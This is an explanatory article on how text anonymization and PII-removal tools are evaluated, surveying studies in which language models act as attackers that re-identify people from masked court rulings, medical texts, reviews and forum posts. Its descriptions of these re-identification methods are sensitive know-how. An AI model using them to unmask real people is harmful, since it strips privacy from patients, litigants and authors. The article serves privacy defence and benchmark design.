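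Invented ages and dates also make a text false. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* that replacements in court and medical texts need to stay true. An editor may replace "bronchitis" with "respiratory disease", but not with a different illness.

Presidio and similar tools use named entity recognition to find details without a fixed format, which regular expressions cannot catch. A trained model assigns words labels such as person, place or date, based partly on the words around them. For example, it can label "Lund" as a person after "Maria" and as a place after "the train to". The tool then removes any words whose label is on its list. Jobs are often not on the list, which is why "harbour pilot" remains in the first four rows. Newer tools give the whole text to a language model with an instruction to remove identifying details. Anthropic,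 for example, has published a prompt for this called PII purifier.

### Recall and the court cases

The usual score is recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{marked details that the tool removed}}{\text{all marked details}}.$$

Before scoring a tool, someone must mark the identifying details in the texts by hand. For a long time, the main collections marked this way were medical. The best tools now reach an F1 score above 0.98 on one set of 1,304 medical records from 2014. But Pilán and colleagues argue that such collections mostly test whether a tool finds details in listed categories, and so can overstate how well it hides people's identities.

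The Text Anonymization Benchmark consists of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which the court publishes with the applicants' names unless they ask for anonymity. Twelve law students in Oslo spent about 800 hours annotating the introductions and statements of facts. Each student received a judgment and the name of one person to protect. They marked every piece of personal information, then decided whether it had to be removed to hide that person's identity and, if so, whether it was a direct or an indirect identifier. For indirect identifiers, they judged whether a motivated outsider could learn the fact from public sources. Pairs of students then checked each other's work.

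Pilán and colleagues also measure entity recall, which counts a detail as removed only if every mention of it is gone. If a tool removes 19 of a name's 20 mentions, recall over single mentions is 95 per cent, but the reader still learns the name. They report entity recall separately for direct and indirect identifiers, so that dozens of removed dates do not hide a missed name.

Even this version treats all indirect identifiers alike. Suppose a longer letter about Maria Lund contains ten details: her name, phone number, email address, patient number, home town, date of admission, age, sex and marital status, and the remark that she steered the burning ferry *Solvik* into port last winter. One tool removes everything except the remark about the ferry. Its recall is 90 per cent, but anyone can look up who steered the *Solvik*. Another tool removes that remark and six other details, leaving her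 age, sex and marital status. Its recall is 70 per cent, but the letter could be about any of thousands of married women aged 47.

Recall also overstates privacy when two passages reveal the same fact. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commenter who was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is 25 now. A tool that hides only one of these statements has a recall of about half, but the other statement still reveals the commenter's age.

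### Estimating whether an attacker can find the person

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, replaced recall with an estimate of how easily an attacker could pick the person out of the US population. Their test has six steps:

1. A program draws a nameless person's record from US census survey data and picks five of nine indirect identifiers at random, such as state, date of birth, race and occupation. It keeps the record only if those five would single the person out with a probability above 90 per cent.
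2. It invents matching direct identifiers, such as a name, an address and a phone number, and picks one of them.
3. GPT-4.1 writes a medical consultation, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript around these details. They appear either in standard form or in an unusual one, such as slang or odd formatting. In a third version, the text only implies the indirect identifiers.
4. The tool under test processes the text.
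5. GPT-4.1, now acting as the attacker, guesses each detail from what is left.
6. The program compares the guesses with the truth and computes the risk $R$.

The risk is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attacker infers a direct identifier,} \\ \kappa & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is the estimated probability of picking the right person from everyone in the country who shares the correctly guessed details. If three people share them, $\kappa$ is about one third. If 40,000 do, it is close to zero. A person counts as re-identified if $R$ is above 0.2, which means that fewer than five people match. Health authorities in Britain use the same threshold of five when they release data.

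The main experiment used 100 profiles and 12 tools. The table shows the share of people the attacker re-identified for some of the tools, and the average across all 12. Azure is Microsoft's commercial service for detecting personal information, and Scrubadub and Textwash are other tools based on entity recognition.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
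| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same prompt | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The average rose from 44 to 69 per cent when identifiers took unusual forms. The tools caught most direct identifiers in standard forms, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones. When the forms were unusual, tools based on entity recognition also missed many direct identifiers.

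Krčo and colleagues describe language models as generally more robust to unusual forms. That may hold for direct identifiers, but the overall figures hardly support it. The average rose from 38 to 67 per cent for the five tools that use language models, and from 41 to 68 per cent for the six that use entity recognition.

Azure had the lowest risk with both standard and unusual forms, but it often deleted harmless text too. GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt removed details more precisely but required more computation. Presidio did much worse outside English. In a smaller test with standard forms, the attacker re-identified 48 per cent of people from Presidio's English output, compared with 88 per cent from its Spanish output and 86 per cent from its Chinese output. Azure and GPT-4.1 each did about equally well in all three languages.

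Every person in the test had an unusually identifying combination of details, so these percentages are not the odds for an average American. Small differences between tools also mean little. For texts that only implied the details, the re-identification rate was 37 per cent after one tool had processed them and 32 per cent when they were left untouched. Removing information should not help an attacker, so the five-point gap is probably noise.

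Long documents are riskier than short ones because a tool has more chances to miss an identifier. When texts contained a single direct identifier in standard form, the worst of four tools missed it in 33 per cent of them. If its misses were independent, it would miss at least one of five identifiers in about 86 per cent of texts, but the measured figure was 94 per cent.

### Rewriting a text until the attacker fails

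The ability that makes language models good attackers can also help protect a text. In what Staab and colleagues call adversarial anonymization, one language model guesses facts about the author and explains which passages revealed them. Another model rewrites those passages. The first model then guesses again from the new version, and the process repeats until the guesses fail or a set number of rounds is reached.

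This can remove clues that entity recognition cannot find. One commenter wrote about walking over to see the "left shark" after their final exams. The commenter named no place, but the left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on Reddit comments by 426 people, using GPT-4 to guess eight attributes such as age, income and location. GPT-4 was right 86.7 per cent of the time on the original comments and 66.3 per cent after Azure had processed them. After GPT-4 rewrote the comments, its guesses were right 45.3 per cent of the time with three rounds of rewriting and 41.6 per cent with five. Five rounds without the attacker's feedback gave less privacy than two rounds with it.

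Some of the attacker's remaining correct guesses do little harm. After three rounds of editing, the attacker still named the right country in 46.1 per cent of cases, but the right city in only 1.3 per cent. Other correct guesses relied on stereotypes. If someone writes about lipstick, the attacker will guess that the author is a woman and will usually be right, even if the editor has removed every statement about the author's sex. Staab and colleagues leave open whether such a guess counts as a leak.

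Fifty participants also rated samples from both methods for readability on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewritten comments scored 0.89 and Azure's scored 0.38. But rewriting can change more than the identifiers, and Staab and colleagues accept that hospitals and courts may want proof that nothing else was changed.

The method depends heavily on being given the right details to hide. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the exact list of details used in their test, the attacker re-identified only 2 per cent of people from texts with standard forms. When they gave it a random third of the list, the figure was 44 per cent, no better than the average tool. GPT-4.1 was both the attacker that the editor worked against and the attacker in the final test, so the 2 per cent figure may make the method look more effective than it is.

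### Matching a record to someone the attacker knows

Even if a hospital's letters don't name Maria Lund, a colleague who knows a few facts about her illness can look for the letter that fits those facts and then read the rest of it. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack in *A False Sense of Privacy*, using MedQA, a set of patient descriptions from medical licensing exams, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

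A language model split each original record into single claims. The attacker received three of these claims, chosen at random and reworded, and a search program looked for the processed record that matched the most of them. A language model then judged how much of the original record's information remained in the record the search found. On 580 claims, its judgments correlated closely with those of three human annotators.

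In the most quoted result, an attack recovered 74 per cent of the information in MedQA after Azure had removed personal details. The same attack recovered 85 per cent from the unprocessed text, so Azure reduced recovery by only 11 percentage points. From the three facts alone, without the dataset, the attacker recovered 20 per cent.

A hospital that shares letters for research needs to prevent anyone from matching a letter to a person. The best measure of that risk here is the share of records that the search program matched correctly, which was 92 per cent for the untouched descriptions and 79 per cent after Azure. The 74 per cent does not measure how many patients an attacker could identify, because exam questions rarely name anyone. Azure therefore had few direct identifiers to remove, and most of what it left was symptoms and test results, which the hospital wants to keep.

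The 79 per cent rate is for a well-informed attacker, because three random claims may include a laboratory value that no colleague would know. When the attacker instead had the first three claims, which are often the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the rate after Azure was 62 per cent, which is still high for facts that could come up in casual conversation.

Xin and colleagues also show why comparing wording is a poor test of privacy. A common measure of this kind gave Azure's output a privacy score of 0.73 out of 1. It gave the unprotected records 0.71, mainly because the attacker's facts were worded differently from the records. Replacing the records with synthetic ones, written by a model trained on the originals, still left 48 per cent of the information available. Adding differential privacy reduced this to about 10 per cent or less, but the resulting descriptions did not help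 answer the exam questions.

### Other people in the same text

A hospital letter may also mention a patient's husband, who has a drinking problem, and the colleague who called the ambulance. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that covers everyone in a document. It contains 144 of the Strasbourg court cases and 531 invented online texts, with 1,712 people and 7,040 personal details between them. A language model first lists the people it can find in the processed text, then infers up to 15 kinds of detail about each.

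If the original text reveals $O_i$ details about person $i$ and the attacker can still infer $A_i$ of them, the collective protection rate is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i O_i}.$$

Suppose the letter reveals ten details about Maria Lund, four about her husband and two about the colleague, and the attacker can still infer two, three and two of them, respectively. The collective rate is $1 - 7/16$, or 56 per cent. The average of the three people's own rates, 80, 25 and 0 per cent, is only 35 per cent, because it gives the colleague the same weight as the patient.

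On the court cases, a tool trained on Pilán and colleagues' annotations removed 99.7 per cent of direct identifiers, measured by entity recall, but its collective protection rate was 33 per cent. The law students had marked only what would identify the applicant, not other people, but this difference in aims explains little of the gap, because the tool protected just 38 per cent of the applicants' own details.

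Adversarial rewriting favours its target more clearly. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor, it protected 47 per cent of the applicants' details but only 36 per cent of everyone's. The invented online texts showed the opposite pattern. Most are short posts about the author's own life, and an edit such as changing "married life with Lisa" to "life with others" protects Lisa as well.

The score gives a person's sex the same weight as a passport number, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, so a protection rate of 33 per cent does not mean that two thirds of the people could be identified. The judgments are also public, so the attacking model may have memorized some details instead of inferring them.

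### Removing what the user asks to remove

The tools described so far work from a general idea of what is private. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow a specific request, such as to generalise all locations but keep the city. They had language models write 1.4 million medical histories, legal documents, text messages and other records about invented people, and built the test from some of these records.

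The test checks for three kinds of leak. In a direct leak, the detail still appears word for word in the processed text. In an inference leak, another model can guess the detail exactly from that text. In a proximity leak, the model's guess is inexact but at least as close to the truth as its guess from the original text. A record passes only if none of the chosen details leaks and everything the user wanted to keep is still there.

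GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, passed on 70 per cent of the ordinary records and 13 per cent of the hard ones. Neither figure is representative of typical documents, because the ordinary set contains only records that Kim and colleagues' software had handled perfectly, and the hard set contains records on which it had failed.

More generally, small error rates add up quickly. On the ordinary records, GPT-5 hid 90 per cent of the chosen details but hid all of them in only 74 per cent of records. Requests in the dataset name 2.9 targets on average, and $0.9^{2.9}$ is about 0.74, so independent misses would produce roughly this result. About two thirds of GPT-5's leaks were direct, meaning it had left the detail in the text. A much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, trained on other records from the dataset, had a pass rate of 72.5 per cent on the ordinary set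 and 12.4 per cent on the hard one. A hospital could run a model of that size on its own computers without sending the letters to an outside company.

### How private people think a text is

All these tests depend on someone deciding which details matter. People agree fairly well on what a text reveals. When Oh and colleagues gave the same documents to more than one annotator, the annotators' values matched for over 90 per cent of the details. People agree much less on how private a text is.

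Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, asked 677 people from 45 countries to rate texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts came from ten collections, including blogs, Enron emails, medical questions, Reddit confessions and restaurant reviews. Each person rated 20 texts, so each text had about 55 ratings. Agreement was 0.39 across the whole group and averaged 0.54 between pairs of participants, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

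The participants' comments suggest that they were judging different things. Some searched for names and places. One rated every text as harmless if it did not identify the writer, whatever else it contained. Others judged by the topic, or by how embarrassed the writer would be if people found out. The instructions did little to clarify what to judge, because the scale combined sensitive content with identifying details.

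Thirteen language models rated the same texts with the same instructions. They agreed much better with the average human rating than with individual people, and Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models can stand in for a general human view of privacy, though not for the range of views. This result is weaker than it seems, because averaging over 55 people cancels out most personal quirks, so any sensible rater will be closer to the average than to one other person. It would be fairer to compare the models' agreement with the average to how well a single person matches the average of the others.

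The study also reports that models tend to rate texts as more private than people do, with averages of 2.6 and 2.4. The difference comes mostly from small models, such as a 1-billion-parameter Llama that averaged 3.6. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged less than people did, at 2.2 and 2.1. About three quarters of the participants lived in Europe or Africa, and the models may have trained on some of the texts, which are all public. The human ratings cost £2,031 and the model ratings less than $20, which gives researchers an incentive to use models despite these limitations.

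### What each score measures

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Marked details that the tool removed | Unmarked clues, and how far each detail narrows the search |
| Re-identification risk | People whom an attacker could single out | Clues outside the list of details used to compute the risk |
| Attribute inference | Facts that a reader can still work out | Whether those facts identify anyone |
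| Ratings | How private a text seems to readers | Whether an attacker could identify the person |

Texts with a low re-identification risk can still cause harm. Pilán and colleagues give the example of a collection of court cases in which everyone of one nationality receives the same verdict. A reader who knows that someone of that nationality is in the collection then knows that person's verdict without finding their case. Attribute inference can detect such leaks, but it also counts facts that are harmless or that the text is meant to convey.

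The letter that mentions only the burning ferry could score well on all four measures. Its recall is 90 per cent. A risk calculation based on census categories could use at most her occupation, and many people are ship's pilots. An attacker asked for age, sex and location might get most of them wrong, and readers might rate a story about a rescue as harmless. The letter would fail only if the attacking model had learned the story in training or the tester let the model search the web.

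## When the attacking model has already read the test documents

Suppose the Karsund hospital removes Maria Lund's name from the letter about the burning ferry, and a language model names her anyway. If the original letter was in the model's training data, the model may have recalled her name from it. In that case, the result is weak evidence that removing the name would also fail against attackers whose models were never trained on the original.

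In a critique published in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, Ochs and Habernal argue that this ambiguity affects the published attacks on PII removal. *When language models remember too much*, a news item from Habernal's research centre, RC Trust, describes an October keynote in which he made the same point. Ochs and Habernal suspect that researchers have greatly overestimated the attacks' success, but they do not claim that PII removal is safe. They conclude that nobody can find out how safe it is without access to private records.

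### What the attackers knew beforehand

The Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland masks names in its rulings, and only the court knows whom they concern. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) ran several language models on 7,673 of these rulings, and the court checked guesses at the masked names. The models named one person correctly. When the researchers tried GPT-4 on the 50 most promising rulings, it kept answering that the person was not in the text.

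They then built an easier test. They linked seven rulings to newspaper reports by hand, using details such as file numbers and prison terms, and collected about 100 articles on each case. A search program picked the five passages closest to each ruling and gave them to GPT-4, which named the right person in five of the seven cases. Ochs and Habernal object that the newspapers had already printed the names, so masking could not have kept them secret.

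That is true of the names, but a ruling usually contains more than the newspaper report. If a newspaper names a man convicted of fraud and the ruling describes his psychiatric treatment, linking the two reveals the treatment. The study is also a poor example of overstated success, because Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases.

In *Man vs the machine*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) used GPT-3 to try to identify 20 celebrities from 1,080 descriptions, which 200 participants had written and the tool Textwash had masked. Ochs and Habernal report that GPT-3 recognised 59 per cent, and 50 per cent when false details replaced the real ones. Patsakis and Lykousas chose celebrities because GPT-3 had probably been trained on text about them. The threat they had in mind involves two organisations with some clients in common. One trains a model on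 its own files, which include text about the shared clients, and uses it to unmask files from the other.

Celebrities are still poor substitutes for ordinary clients. Ochs and Habernal got ChatGPT to produce Emma Watson's details from a few keywords. They also show that the score depends on who is more famous. A masked description of an outspoken feminist actress with a well-known film role fits both Watson and Angelina Jolie. If the model answers "Emma Watson", the attack succeeds when the original text was about Watson and fails when it was about Jolie, even though the masked text is the same.

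The reconstruction attack by Lukas and colleagues worked with models fine-tuned on the unmasked originals and scored zero with models fine-tuned on masked text. Ochs and Habernal take this as proof that the leak came from the model's memory, and they are very probably right. The experiment measured what an attacker can learn from a model about its training data. It is misleading only if used as evidence that a masked document is unsafe by itself.

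Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, gave their attacker a database of background documents. One program finds relevant passages, and a language model uses them to fill the gaps one by one. The attack recovered up to 80 per cent of the masked passages. Charpentier and Lison acknowledge that the originals of two of the three collections, Wikipedia biographies and Strasbourg court cases, were probably in the model's training data. Ochs and Habernal also traced one recovered name to a Polish government agent who appears in other Strasbourg cases. However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack did better with more background documents, which should make no difference if the model is only reproducing its training data.

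*Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (Morris, Chiu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence that masks words in Wikipedia biographies until an attacking model no longer ranks the right person near the top. The model could still identify some people with 95 per cent of the words masked. Morris and colleagues thought memorization unlikely. Ochs and Habernal disagree, because the model had trained on Wikipedia and then again on these biographies, and may have recognised the sentence structure. If so, the method masks far more text than needed against an attacker who had never read the originals.

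Ochs and Habernal treat all this prior knowledge as leakage, but real attackers probably share some of it, such as what a model learned from a newspaper story about Maria Lund. They will almost never share a model's memory of the original of a hospital letter, because hospitals don't publish the originals.

An attacking model usually needs some prior knowledge to recover a name, because details such as a seizure or a ferry don't imply the words "Maria Lund". A model that has never read about her and cannot search the web can name her only if the text still contains her name or the model guesses it by chance. A test that rules out all prior knowledge can therefore measure whether a model works out ages and places, but private names will almost always appear safe.

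### Czech court notices and travel videos

Ochs and Habernal's own experiment came close to such a test. Their attacker was gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for download on 5 August 2025. They looked for texts it had probably not trained on and settled on two sets:

- 28 notices that Czech courts had posted online in October 2018. The courts remove the links to such notices within 30 days, but these files were still on the server, and Ochs and Habernal came across them by luck.
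- Transcripts of 41 travel videos that people had uploaded to YouTube in the two months after the model's release. Each video had fewer than 100 views.

They translated the Czech notices into English and masked both sets with Presidio's patterns and a model that detects names. They then asked gpt-oss-120b to list the clues in each text and make three guesses for every masked detail. A guess counted only if it matched the original exactly. gpt-oss-120b recovered 19.1 per cent of the masked details in the videos and 5.5 per cent of those in the notices. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

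| Masked detail | Videos | Court notices |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 145 of 747 (19.4%) | 35 of 294 (11.9%) |
| Organisations | 21 of 151 (13.9%) | 7 of 190 (3.7%) |
| Names of people | 17 of 110 (15.5%) | 2 of 243 (0.8%) |
| Nationalities, religions and political groups | 30 of 102 (29.4%) | 0 of 2 |
| Dates, contact details and other numbers | 1 of 10 | 0 of 76 |

Hardly any of this exposed a private person. The two Czech names were apparently the same name, in a sentence certifying a true copy that appeared three times in one notice. The masking software missed the name once, and the model copied it into the other two gaps. Most of the names recovered from the videos belonged to public or religious figures, such as Buddha and Monty Python. The model did not recover the names of the video makers who introduced themselves.

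Masked places were easier to identify. In one video about a family trip, the software masked "New York" and "Times Square" but left "I Love NY gift shop" and a remark about giant billboards and crowds. It should have masked the shop's name, which includes the city. The remark about billboards only helps someone who knows what Times Square looks like. Ochs and Habernal count this general knowledge as another leak that PII removal cannot prevent, since travel guides and Wikipedia describe the square.

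That goes too far. Every realistic attacker knows what famous places look like, including that Times Square has billboards. This family's visit is not common knowledge, so a masked text that still places them in New York has failed to hide where they were.

The scoring distorts the results in both directions. For one gap where the original was "New York", the model guessed "New York City", "NYC" and "Manhattan", and the test counted all three as wrong. A model with no clues also falls back on common names. For a masked Czech name, it guessed Jan Novák, Petra Svobodová and Martin Dvořák. None of these people appeared in the notices, but if one had, the test would have recorded a privacy breach even though the model had only guessed a common name.

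Averages also hide large differences between documents. The model recovered nothing from 10 of the videos and 11 of the notices, but about half of the details in the worst video and over a third in the worst notice. Ochs and Habernal attribute much of the model's success to identifiers that the software missed. They recommend that a person check every document before release, advice that applies regardless of what the attacking model has read.

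### Comparing seen and unseen documents

A tester who controls the training can measure how much memory contributes. Suppose the Karsund hospital masks 400 letters and picks 200 of them at random. It trains a model on the originals of those 200 and keeps the other 200 originals out. Then it asks the model to name the patient in all 400 masked letters. To estimate how many names come out right by luck, it also scores each answer against the name of a different patient. These results are invented:

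| | Originals in the training data | Originals kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patient named | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Answer matches a different patient | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

If $r_{\text{seen}}$ and $r_{\text{unseen}}$ are the success rates on the two groups of letters, the effect of having read the originals is

$$r_{\text{seen}} - r_{\text{unseen}} = 30\% - 12\% = 18 \text{ percentage points}.$$

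With 200 letters in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 26 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the remaining 12 per cent, about 2 points are luck. The other 10 must come from names that the masking missed, or from clues in the letters combined with other text in the model's training data, such as a newspaper story about the *Solvik*.

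The 12 per cent is the better estimate of what an outsider could do. The 30 per cent applies to someone who can use a model that the hospital trained on the originals. A tester who used only letters from the training data would report 30 per cent and wrongly blame the masking for all of it. A critic who rejected the whole experiment as contaminated would lose the 12 per cent estimate.

If the model's earlier training data is public, the tester can search it for the 24 patients whom the model named without their letters. If a news story in the data mentions a patient, the story and the letter together probably exposed her. If the data doesn't mention her at all, her masked letter is worth checking, because it may still contain her name.

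The random choice is essential. Comparing old court rulings with recent ones would repeat the mistake that spoiled WikiMIA, because the two groups would differ in age and perhaps in the amount of press coverage.

Outsiders cannot run this experiment on a commercial model, because its training is over and the developer keeps the data secret. They would first have to use membership inference to find out which test documents the model had read. According to RC Trust, Habernal said in his keynote that membership inference can provide evidence in copyright cases, but not definitive proof. It is even less useful for deciding which documents to remove from a benchmark.

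Suppose 500 of 1,000 masked rulings were in the training data, and a tester removes every ruling that a membership test flags. The better version of the attack by Banaei and colleagues caught 8.8 per cent of single documents at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. At those rates, the tester would remove 44 rulings that were in the training data and 5 that were not. The share of contaminated rulings would fall from 50 per cent to 48.

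Even if a perfect membership test showed that a ruling was absent from the training data, the data could still contain a news report, summary or paraphrase of the same case.

### Where clean test documents could come from

Researchers can attack with a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo 2, and drop every test document that appears in that data. Ochs and Habernal object that such models reason much less well than commercial ones, which makes them unrealistically weak attackers. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of privacy, but a successful one would be more convincing, since a stronger model would presumably do at least as well.

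Another option is to use text written after the attacking model's release, as Ochs and Habernal did with the videos. The release date is safer than the cutoff date that developers publish. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, point out that the cutoff generally covers only pretraining, and developers train models on further text afterwards. But new documents often concern people and places that older ones describe, and a public test set may be in the next model's training data. An attacker that can search the web may also find the original document.

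If the test documents are synthetic, the attacking model cannot recall the originals, because none exist. Ochs and Habernal raise several objections to synthetic documents. A model that writes them may reproduce real personal details from its own training data. It may also choose the names that the attacking model would guess first, such as James Smith, which makes attacks look too successful. Invented texts may also lack the links between personal details and their context that real texts contain, which makes attacks look too weak. Generating the texts under differential privacy would limit copying, but the results are often incoherent.

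These are good reasons to doubt an exact percentage from a test such as RAT-Bench, but weaker reasons to dismiss comparisons between tools, since a shared bias toward "James Smith" should help an attacker about equally against two tools that remove the name.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) uses invented documents about real people. Wen and Li took 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives, and collected facts from web pages they had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work, and Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers. The interviews could not have been in an attacking model's training data, but other text about the people might have been.

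Without web search, three models with downloadable weights named 15 to 28 per cent of the interviewees. With search, the best five setups named 47 to 48 per cent. For one of the models, Kimi K3, Wen and Li could distinguish fairly well between what it already knew and what it learned from searching. In some successful attacks, it put the right name in a search query before any page could have supplied it. With search turned off, it still named 81 per cent of these people. In other cases, it first found the name on a page, and without search it named only 25 per cent of those people.

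Masking with Presidio helped only moderately. On 143 interviews that at least one attacker had already solved, it lowered the average success rate of 12 attackers from 75.1 to 62.0 per cent, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3 per cent of them. These interviews are harder to protect than most, so the figures do not represent a typical interview. Presidio changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters because the direct identifiers were already gone. Replacing details with plausible false ones lowered the average success rate to 34.2 per cent, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

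All 822 people had chosen to be findable online, so Wen and Li warn against applying the rates to the general population. Their design still addresses the main objection to the older studies, because a model cannot have memorized an interview that did not exist when it was trained.

That leaves private records. Hospitals and courts may let researchers work on their premises, usually with limits on what they can publish. Without such access, Ochs and Habernal asked their institution's ethics board for permission to use leaked documents. They planned to mask the documents, try to undo the masking in a secure environment, and publish only the method and summary statistics. The board refused for three reasons:

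- The people in the documents had not consented, and the board considered it illegal for a public institution to do research on leaked personal data.
- A successful attack could expose people in masked documents that are already public, and the proposal had no clear plan to prevent this.
- Synthetic data might do instead.

Ochs and Habernal accept that the legal problem rules out using leaked data, but they dispute the other two points. They argue that cryptographers routinely publish attacks on encryption so that others can repair it, and that keeping an attack secret means institutions go on releasing badly protected text. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved a similar study, which identified people behind online accounts, and the researchers withheld their code and prompts. The lack of consent is the strongest of the first board's reasons, because handling the results carefully cannot make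 up for it.

People can also consent to share their own private text, a source that Ochs and Habernal leave out when they list companies, public institutions and leaks. Six researchers gave Desai and colleagues 398 confidential peer reviews they had written. Volunteers are not typical, and a hospital letter also concerns people other than the patient, but a few hundred donated letters would be enough for a useful test.

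### Naming people from what they write

The largest test on private text so far required models to identify who wrote a text, rather than whose name had been masked in it. Reviewers for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, assess papers anonymously. Desai and colleagues tested models on 15,136 reviews from 2020 by 3,342 reviewers. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One of the researchers, a former programme co-chair of the conference, ran the attack himself so that his colleagues never had access to the reviews. The models received a single review, without web search or a list of candidates.

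Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55.4 per cent of the reviews. It cannot have memorized the reviews, so it must have identified the reviewers from their other writing. The researchers also had the model rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown, and 76 per cent of those by people it rated as most familiar.

Both the content and the style of a text seem to help models identify its author. In a test on 34 recent research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author for 12 per cent of the papers when given only five keywords and asked to suggest two researchers working on the problem. The figure rose to 53 per cent with the title and abstract, and to 76 per cent with the full text. Having another model rewrite the text to disguise its style lowered two models' success rates on the donated reviews from about 41 to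 15 per cent, but hardly helped on research papers.

Most people have published far less than a machine learning researcher. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2 per cent of comments by people who had not posted there. A patient like Maria Lund would probably be hard to identify this way. The doctor who wrote her letter may be easier to identify, especially if he or she has published many articles, and the doctor's name would point to the hospital and the town.

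A model that can search the web can also identify less prolific writers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. People who link their accounts are not trying to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for those who are.

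The same researchers attacked real interviews that Anthropic had held with scientists about their use of AI and published with some details removed. The model apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research. Tests of PII removal try to imitate this kind of real release, but here there was no answer key, so the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be sure of them.

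*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes another approach. A program measures features of an author's style and passes them to a language model, which compares the text with each candidate's profile. Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on what people wrote about, and they suggest combining that evidence with evidence from style.

### Whether an attacker's memory should count

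One argument against excluding memorization from a test is that real attackers also use models that have read the web. Lermen and colleagues make this argument about their own results. They suspect that most training collections include Hacker News and Reddit, but argue that memorization would not make the threat any smaller for the people on those sites.

They also doubt that memory explains their results, because the models did better when they had more time to reason. But Desai and colleagues found that more reasoning also helps a model recall people who are barely familiar to it, which weakens that evidence. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, its success rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort to 38 per cent at the highest.

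The argument about real attackers is right when the target is public. If a model can name the person behind a Reddit account because it was trained on thousands of their posts, that person is exposed whether the model memorized their identity or inferred it. A test that removed all data about its subjects from the attacker's training data would therefore understate the risk.

It fails when the test documents are public and the documents that need protection are not. The Strasbourg court publishes most applicants' names, so a model can learn them from the original judgments. Its success on masked copies may then depend on having been trained on those originals, and a hospital letter has no public original. In the invented experiment, it would therefore be a mistake to use the 30 per cent rate to predict what a stranger could do with masked letters. The 12 per cent rate would be reasonable,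 provided the stranger's model had been trained on about as much local news as the hospital's.

A report of an attack should state whether the model's training data could have included the original document, other texts about the person, or neither, and whether the model could search the web. Otherwise, readers cannot tell which documents the success rate applies to.

### Whether public researchers can settle the question

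Ochs and Habernal conclude that public researchers currently cannot attack masked documents in a "transparent, reproducible, and trustworthy manner", but this is too strong for some of the questions they raise. Showing that PII removal can fail takes only one clean example, and their own court notices include one in which the software left a name visible. Comparing two tools doesn't require private records, as long as the attacker has the same knowledge in both tests.

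A contaminated test can still be informative when the attack fails. If a capable model that has read the originals cannot restore the names, a similar model that hasn't read them is unlikely to do better. The Swiss result of one person identified in 7,673 rulings is weak evidence of this kind, because most of the models were small, GPT-4 may have been declining to answer, and nobody knows how many of the people a skilled attacker could have found.

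Their conclusion does hold for the number a hospital most needs, the share of its own patients whom an outsider could identify. Tests on celebrities, court cases and invented people cannot measure that share. Someone has to test real letters on site and check the answers against the true names. The ICML study shows that this can work if a person who already has lawful access runs the attack and publishes only totals. Outsiders could not repeat the study on the same reviews, but another conference could run the same test on its own reviews, just as a second hospital could repeat the first one's experiment on its own letters.

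Ochs and Habernal would rather researchers start with theory, by defining mathematically what the attacker knows, which data each party holds and how the defence works. They don't think differential privacy fits, because the problem here is who has received which information about whom. Contextual integrity comes closer, but they consider the existing attempt to formalise it, from 2006, too far from being usable for PII removal. They leave the new framework to future work.

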